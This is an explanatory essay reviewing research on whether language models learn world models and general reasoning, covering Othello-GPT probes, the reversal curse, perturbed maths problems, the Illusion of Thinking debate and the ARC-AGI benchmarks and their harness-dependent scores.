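In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then looked inside the network to see what it had learned. The training data contained only the names of squares, not the rules or a picture of the board. After training on random legal games, only about one in 10,000 of the model's predicted moves was illegal.

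Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to classify each square as empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. To check that the network used this information, they altered its activity so that the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions that can't occur in a legal game. The network had therefore built a working model of the board from text-like data alone. Similarly, in 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a text-only model, as it processed the places' names.

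But accurate predictions do not guarantee a correct model of the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always gave legal turns and usually found a route to the destination. Yet the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions included streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. These errors mattered when a network had to take a detour. Forcing it off its chosen route at about 1% of turns cut its share of successful journeys from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

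Training data made a large difference. Networks trained on random walks through the city coped much better with detours than those trained on the shortest routes. When Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on Othello, a network trained on random games had a nearly perfect model of the board, while one trained on championship games did not. Good players avoid most legal moves, just as taxis avoid most roundabout routes, so records of their games and trips omit much of what is possible. These failures therefore reflect the difficulty of learning a model of the world from narrow data.

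In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, gravity is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula they recovered did not resemble this law, and it changed depending on which solar systems they used. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb for continuing orbits instead of a single law behind them.

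They also gave three general language models, including OpenAI's o3, the strengths of some forces and asked for the rest. Their training text included a great deal about Newton's law, but the models failed to apply it to the numbers, so their answers did not follow it either.

### Whether an imitator can surpass its sources

Contrary to a related claim, training a model to imitate people does not in itself prevent it from doing better than they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An author can multiply 89 by 97 and write "8,633 = 89 × 97". To predict what follows the equals sign, a model has to factor 8,633, which is harder than multiplying. If the primes are large enough, no person can factor their product. This shows that training rewards abilities greater than the author's, but not that a model will acquire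 them.

In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed that a model can play chess better than the people it imitates. They trained transformers on online games between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The transformers trained on the 1,000 and 1,300 groups reached a rating of about 1,500.

The improvement came from how the software picked moves. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the rest divide evenly among six mistakes, at 10% each. A network that copies these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time. If the software always picks the most likely move, it plays the best one every time. This works like a vote among the players, in which no single mistake gets as many votes as the best move. It doesn't help when most players make the same mistake, and the network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them.

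Training on checked outcomes avoids this restriction because it rewards success instead of similarity to a person. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, winning 28 and losing none. DeepSeek showed a similar effect in a language model in January 2025. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with automatic checks of the model's final answers and no worked solutions from people. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

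Some of that gain may have come from models solving more reliably the problems they could already solve occasionally. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that base models solved at least as many problems as versions trained with reinforcement learning when each model could make a very large number of attempts. In their experiments, the training made models more reliable without clearly extending what they could solve. But AI systems have since produced mathematical proofs that no person had written, so there is now little reason to think that they cannot go beyond their human sources.

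### What models learn from in 2026

Language models no longer learn only from text. GPT-4 accepted images in 2023, and the current GPT models can operate a computer using screenshots. Reinforcement learning can also train a model on the results of programs it runs, which the Java thought experiment left out. Human ratings of chatbot answers give at least an indirect signal of whether a reply suited what the user meant.

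Bender and Koller explicitly limited their argument to systems trained only to predict strings, and they accepted that a system with other kinds of data might learn meaning. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, whether or not it was right about GPT-2. LeCun's conclusion about "just training on text" doesn't apply to it either, but he has other objections to how language models work, including that their errors compound in long outputs.

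### World models

LeCun wants to replace language models with world models. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A robot with such a model could simulate many series of actions and choose one that leads to its goal. LeCun says that pure language models do no such search, and that those that generate many answers and pick the best do only a primitive form of it.

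LeCun also thinks that a world model should not predict every detail. A language model can give a probability to each token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. In a film of a tree on a windy day, the exact position of each leaf is unpredictable, but it is easy to predict that the tree will stay in place. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the input into a summary that leaves out such details, then predicts the summary of what comes next. The main difficulty is that the network can make prediction trivial by giving every input the same summary, so training has to prevent this.

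He left Meta to build such systems at a new company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). The best-known result came from Meta's V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, before the company existed. The model learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then plan movements for arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an object and move it. Another world model, DreamerV3, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, by practising largely on its own predictions of the game.

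*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) used a new game with written rules to compare programs trained in a simulator of the game with language models that played from text descriptions. The programs won about 79% of the time, and the language models won 11%. The comparison was uneven because the programs had practised the game and the language models had not. The simulator came from the written rules, so the text contained everything needed to build a model of that world.

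### Language models in control of robots

A language model with no usable grasp of physical space should be poor at controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had models write code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

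GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing the melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart at a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. The models did much worse at handling loose household objects. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

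Robots are easier to control in simulation than in a real room, but tests on real robots show the same rapid progress. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese report, describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models control a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6% of attempts across 16 tasks, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

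Language models now hold the top two places in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of every design made specifically for robots, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that evaluates such systems. Playground also notes that the robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Because the language models were trained on images as well as text, their success does not show that text alone would have been enough. It does count against LeCun's view, reported by Brown University (2026), that the language-model approach is essentially a dead end, at least for models that can also process images.

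## Experiments with harder and reworded problems

A model that answers a question correctly may have learned a general procedure, or it may have seen nearly the same question in training. To find out which, researchers keep the underlying problem the same and change its size, its wording or how familiar it is. Similarly, a child who has only memorized the times tables can answer 7 × 8 but not 347 × 289, which requires a general procedure such as long multiplication.

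A score that falls as problems get longer doesn't prove that a model lacks a procedure for solving them, because the model may have the procedure but make occasional slips. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and the slips are independent, it will finish a 10-step problem correctly about 90% of the time but a 200-step problem only about 13% of the time. Changing a problem's names or numbers without making it longer is a cleaner test, because slips should then be about as common as before.

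### Multiplication and logic puzzles

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 multiplication problems, logic puzzles and a task of choosing numbers from a list, each in a range of sizes. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 4% with four-digit numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. In the logic puzzles, the model had to work out from clues which owner, pet and so on belonged to each house in a street. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each.

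The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which included three-digit by three-digit problems but no four-digit by three-digit ones. It solved nearly all new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but only 2% of the four-by-three problems. Occasional slips cannot explain this drop, because long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for the smaller size and twelve for the larger. A model that got 99% of the smaller problems right by this method should get almost 99% of the larger ones, so GPT-3 had not learned long multiplication. Showing it the full working during training did not help with larger problems, and neither did training it long after its score had levelled off, which cost $50,000 in one run.

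Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of each problem to pieces they had seen in training. For example, 347 × 289 is 100,283. The final 3 depends only on 7 × 9, and rounding both numbers gives the first two digits, 10, so a model can get the first and last digits right without doing the full multiplication. The models learned shortcuts like these. In one test, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working.

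Dziri and colleagues also argued that writing one token after another is "a fundamental challenge" that step-by-step solutions could not overcome. Two years later, models largely overcame it with long step-by-step working. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested models on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. GPT-5 scored 97.8% on multiplication with reasoning at its maximum and 14.2% at its minimum. The researchers told the models not to use a calculator, but could not check what happened inside the companies' systems. The models also used a lot of computation, between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single difficult calculation.

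Reinforcement learning may explain part of the change. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained on multiplication problems, only some of which (10% or 25%, for example) included the working. After this training, a model that always chose the most likely next token got almost nothing right, because it usually guessed the answer without working it out. In some runs, a model that sampled tokens according to their probabilities was right about as often as the training data had included working. Reinforcement learning rewarded those correct answers, and accuracy rose to about 100%. A test of the model before this stage would have suggested that it could not multiply.

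The kinds of mistake a model makes also give evidence of how it works. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that small Qwen2.5 models did clearly better on multiplication problems that appeared in a large body of text, as would be expected if they relied on memory. Larger Qwen2.5 models had more trouble with carrying, and their wrong answers were more often off by a multiple of ten, up to 100. If a model answers 1,006 for 34 × 29, which is 986, the last digit is right and the mistake is further left, much like a pupil's error in long multiplication.

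Reasoning models did much better than other models on logic puzzles, but still did worse as the puzzles grew. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 puzzles with two to six houses and two to six attributes. OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% of them (the best of three runs) and DeepSeek-R1 78.7%, while the best model without reasoning training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 36.2%. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements, which for five of each is 120⁵, or about 25 billion. On puzzles with at least that many arrangements, o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 17.0%.

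Lin and colleagues took the decline as a sign of "inherent constraints" in how current models reason. But they point out that these puzzles are NP-complete, so any solver with limited time or computing power, including a person with an hour, will fail on large enough ones.

The size of that budget can even reverse the ranking of models. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, tested versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights on the same puzzles, with at most 4,096 tokens per response. The version trained to follow instructions solved 66.1%, while the version trained for long reasoning solved only 27.5%, probably because it ran out of tokens. A third version solved 52.7% by itself, and 84.9% when it translated the clues into input for a conventional puzzle-solving program and could correct its translation if the program found no solution or more than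 one. Much of its difficulty was therefore in searching for the solution, not in understanding the clues.

### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model trained on a fact in one direction could answer questions about it in the other. They invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and trained GPT-3 on sentences that gave the description first and the name second. The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given a description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given a name. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts that when the training sentences put the name first, the right name was no more likely than a random one to follow the description.

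The effect also appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) cites these figures as evidence that models know the rules of family relationships but fail to carry out the inference. That interpretation is doubtful, because Berglund and colleagues noted that a model can reverse a fact in its prompt. The difficulty is in retrieving a fact from the weights. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more likely after his, but not the reverse.

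A fair test also has to use a question that the original fact answers. "Anna is Ben's mother" implies that Ben is Anna's child, but not that Ben is Anna's mother. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes this point about the inference "A is B, so B is A", which is invalid for most relations.

The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a Chinese model trained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Meta's Llama scored zero. Changing how Llama was trained on the new facts raised its score by about 70 points. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words, are also less prone to the curse.

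The reversal curse persists in models that predict text from left to right. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a model trained on statements about invented married couples, such as "the husband of Alice is…", still had zero accuracy on the reverse question. Adding sentences of the form "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" to the training data raised accuracy to nearly 50%. These sentences contain no new information about who married whom, so the model had lacked practice at linking the two directions.

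A reasoning model can sometimes get around the problem. If asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it could list famous actors and name each one's mother, because it learned the fact in the direction from son to mother. This works only if her son is on the list.

### Likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "tea" becomes "ufb" and "ten" becomes "ufo". Decoding either word takes the same steps, but if the decoded sentence begins "she drank a cup of", "tea" is far more likely than "ten" to come next.

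In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, because they are trained to produce likely text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was likely, but only 13% when it was unlikely. The researchers found similar effects in other tasks, such as reversing a list of words. Models also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones of about the same difficulty.

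The prediction follows from how evidence combines with expectation. Suppose a model's decoding of the last letter favours "ten" over "tea" by 9 to 1, but "tea" is 1,000 times as likely after "a cup of". Together, these favour "tea", the wrong answer, by 1,000 to 9. If the decoding were more reliable and favoured "ten" by a million to one, the combined odds would favour "ten" by 1,000 to 1. More careful working should therefore weaken the effect, and perfect working would remove it.

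Reasoning training had not removed the effect of answer likelihood by late 2024. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same group reported that o1 decoded 92% of the likeliest messages and 47% of the least likely. o1 was much better than GPT-4 at both, but its gap was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. o1 also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. This is the clearest case of an effect carrying over from ordinary language models to reasoning models, though o1 is now two years old.

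People show the same tendency when they read a misspelled word as the word they expected, but a person told to decode letter by letter, with pencil and paper, can largely suppress it.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions from each template. A model that had memorized the published questions should do worse on the new ones.

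Many of the models scored lower on the new versions, but the strongest barely changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the original benchmark and averaged 94.9% on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed that scores varied from one set of 100 questions to another. Chance accounts for some of this variation, since a model with a true accuracy of 80% will typically score between 76% and 84% on a set of this size.

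A second test added a clause that looked relevant but was not. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses cut accuracy by as much as 65 percentage points, with drops of 32 points in GPT-4o and 17.5 in o1-preview. Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that the models were imitating the steps of solutions in their training data rather than reasoning logically.

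The added clause hardly lengthens the calculation, so slips in arithmetic cannot explain these drops. Besides imitation, another explanation is that school problems rarely include useless details, so a reader may assume that the small kiwis matter. Some pupils would probably subtract them too. The effect was already much smaller in o1-preview than in most other models. Since o1-preview dates from September 2024, the study can't show whether any of the effect remains in the GPT-6 models.

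### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the most widely discussed experiment of this kind. They chose four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Where reasoning models broke down |
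|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one free space | (N + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs |
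| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks in stacks, moving only the top ones | Roughly proportional to N | By 30 blocks |

The main comparisons were between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and between DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its non-reasoning model V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero.

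Two further results seemed to rule out simple explanations for the collapse in accuracy. As the puzzles approached the size at which it occurred, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were far from their token limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put a complete procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. Carrying out a solution should take less work than finding one, so the researchers suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

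The researchers repeated the second test with Checker Jumping, but the procedure in that prompt was a search that tried each possible move in turn and backed up from dead ends. Such a search can take many more steps than the solution itself, so only the Tower of Hanoi result shows how well the models follow a fixed recipe.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Anthropic's model Claude Opus had written. The reply pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple team had tested such cases and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases but kept their conclusion, because the models had mostly failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

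Lawsen's second objection was that the longest answers exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes 40,950 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 81,910. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the limit can't explain the failures at 8 disks, because that solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early does not produce a wrong move, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with 8 disks typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

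Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This removes the limit for a user who wants the puzzle solved, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and the models have almost certainly seen the program many times. Shojaee and colleagues compared writing a program to using software in an exam that tests integration by hand.

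Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting where the last one ended. The model still failed consistently with about 8 disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved the same disks back and forth.

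On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four when given only solvable versions. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair version is easier because a boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so nobody is separated from their agent. This takes 197 crossings but no planning. With five pairs and a boat for three, very few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the model's success shows that it could repeat a simple pattern about 200 times without error.

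These reruns used a model from 2025. The Tower of Hanoi result also depends on the harness, the software that prompts the model and processes its answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disk puzzle by requesting one move at a time and taking votes on each.

### Slips or a missing procedure

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that the collapse comes from an accumulation of small errors in attention. When a text contains many similar tokens, such as digits or disk numbers, each position should attend to one or two of them and ignore the rest, but it also gives a little weight to the wrong ones. The longer the text, the more of these errors add up, until the total is large enough to change a token. For a task of length c, they predict an accuracy of

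a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is the noise per token, q is roughly the number of plausible wrong answers, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. On a graph this drop looks like a sudden collapse, although the model works the same way at every length.

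Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their Tower of Hanoi task, they shuffled the disks' labels so the models could not recite a memorized solution. The prompt also gave a rule for which disk to move. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk's rank by size, starting from the smallest. Move 12, for example, is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, and the formula fitted the decline. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that noise explains such errors better than the limits theorists have proved for function composition.

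The good fit is not strong evidence by itself, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many falling curves. A version in which errors accumulate more slowly fitted about as well. The formula also did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, but it did once the prompt prescribed a method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it had no single general procedure for addition, although it could follow one given in the prompt.

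Another experiment supports this more directly, because it changed the supposed cause. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that 352 became 3x² + 5x + 2. The powers of x marked each digit's place, which made it easier to attend to the right digit. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

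### Comparisons with people

To tell whether a failure shows a weakness peculiar to machines, we need to know how people do on the same test. Dziri and colleagues noted that people can multiply three-digit numbers once they know the rules, but did not measure how often people multiply four-digit numbers correctly. The Apple team did not test people on its puzzles. Someone who had to write out 255 Tower of Hanoi moves, without seeing the disks and with no second chance after an error, might well fail too, and we would not conclude from this that they couldn't reason.

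A useful comparison between people and models would give both the same text, ban on tools and marking, with scratch paper for people in place of a chain of thought. It should also look at how scores change between versions of a problem, since a person and a model can have the same average but struggle with different versions. The designers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, did have people attempt their tasks.

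Shojaee and colleagues found that the models they tested did worse on the 2025 edition of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 edition. Human contestants had done better in 2025, which suggested that the 2025 problems were not harder. The researchers therefore suspected that some of the 2024 problems had been in the models' training data.

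## Benchmarks built around an ability thought to be missing

Researchers can write new test questions when a model may have been trained on the existing ones. Some also design benchmarks to test one ability, such as common sense, that they believe current methods lack. A system without that ability should fail, no matter how much text it was trained on.

This reasoning can go wrong in two ways, and both have happened. The task may turn out to be solvable without the ability, in which case a pass proves little. Or a system may have the ability but fail for another reason, such as losing its notes halfway through.

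### The trophy and the suitcase

"The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Readers know at once that "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase, although the grammar is the same. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example. Levesque argued that word statistics would not help, because the two sentences are almost identical, and that a program that answered reliably would very probably be doing what we call thinking in people.

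In a 2016 competition the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019, transformers trained on ordinary text and then on thousands of similar sentences scored above 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues, two of whom had helped to design the challenge, accepted that machines had beaten it but did not accept that they therefore had common sense. Some of the sentences were easier than intended. If a tree has crashed through a roof and "it" needs repairing, a program can pick the roof because people write about repairing roofs more often than repairing trees.

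### Intelligence as learning speed

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued more broadly in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that most benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data. If one player reaches a given standard at a new game after ten rounds and another needs a million, they end up equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning skills on unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation he later set up with Mike Knoop, puts it as "how quickly can you learn new skills?"

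His benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first pair shows a blue outline on a black background, before and after the space inside it turns yellow. The second pair has two blue outlines, one with a gap in it, and only the closed one is filled. The test grid has five outlines of different shapes, two of them open, so the solver should fill the other three. The solver gets no credit if any cell is wrong.

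Memorizing should not help, because each puzzle has its own rule and the official test puzzles are secret. Each puzzle also gives too few examples for ordinary statistical learning. The only prior knowledge needed is what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry.

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that the first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Chollet later estimated that such methods could solve up to 50%, so perhaps half of the puzzles could be solved without the ability he wanted to measure.

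### What changed in late 2024

Making language models larger barely improved their scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In the same article, Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs. In his account, the model retrieves and runs the program that best fits a prompt, but it cannot combine several into a new one when none fits.

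Specialized systems did better, raising the best score in the 2024 competition from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). An important technique was test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using the examples in each puzzle before the network answers.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published results for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The test used 100 semi-private puzzles, which are unpublished but are shown to companies' models during testing. o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at a cost of $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, at about $4,560 per puzzle. The extra attempts cost roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 per puzzle.

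Chollet concluded that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm" because its chain of thought worked as a new program written for each puzzle. He acknowledged that his account of how o3 did this was partly guesswork. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Still, earlier GPT models had scored near zero for four years even as they grew, and the jump came with reasoning. This is good evidence that the limit was specific to models that answer without working through the problem.

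### A harder version of the same puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize (2025) launched on 24 March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. Chollet had expected o3 to score below 30% on it, even with a great deal of computing power.

Scores depended heavily on the budget. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition, where entries run on limited hardware, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. That December, the start-up Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

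A year later, the cheap systems had surpassed that figure. ARC Prize released its 2026 results on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, which won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). A network trained from scratch with only 76 million weights, fewer than GPT-1 had, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, which was higher than the winning score of 2025.

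### Games without instructions

ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of a few keys or click on a cell. The player is not told the controls, the rules or the aim, and has to work them out by experimenting and then plan how to win. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

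The score measures how few actions the player needs. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, it ranked those who finished by their number of actions and took the middle one, or the slower of the middle two, so the third best of either four or five. If this baseline is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, its score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)²

A model that takes 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a five-level game the fifth counts five times as much as the first. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions as the baseline on those three levels, it would score 10%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for slower levels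 but cannot raise a game's score above 100%.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one, which was a condition for including it. However, OpenAI estimated from the official logs of the public games that the average human score was 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8%. By then GPT-5.6 Sol had settled open problems in mathematics, so its trouble with simple games seemed to show that it lacked some ability.

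### One model, two scores

OpenAI's engineers looked at how Sol was playing and found that two features of the harness caused much of the problem (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most about 42 grids of 4,096 cells each, while some levels take a person 50 actions.

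OpenAI changed both settings. The model kept its reasoning from turn to turn, and when the history grew too long, it was summarized instead of cut off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

News reports often put the 38.3% next to the official 7.8%, which came from the harder semi-private games. In September, people made a similar mismatched comparison between GPT-6 Astra's best score of 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The table lists the conditions separately.

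| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
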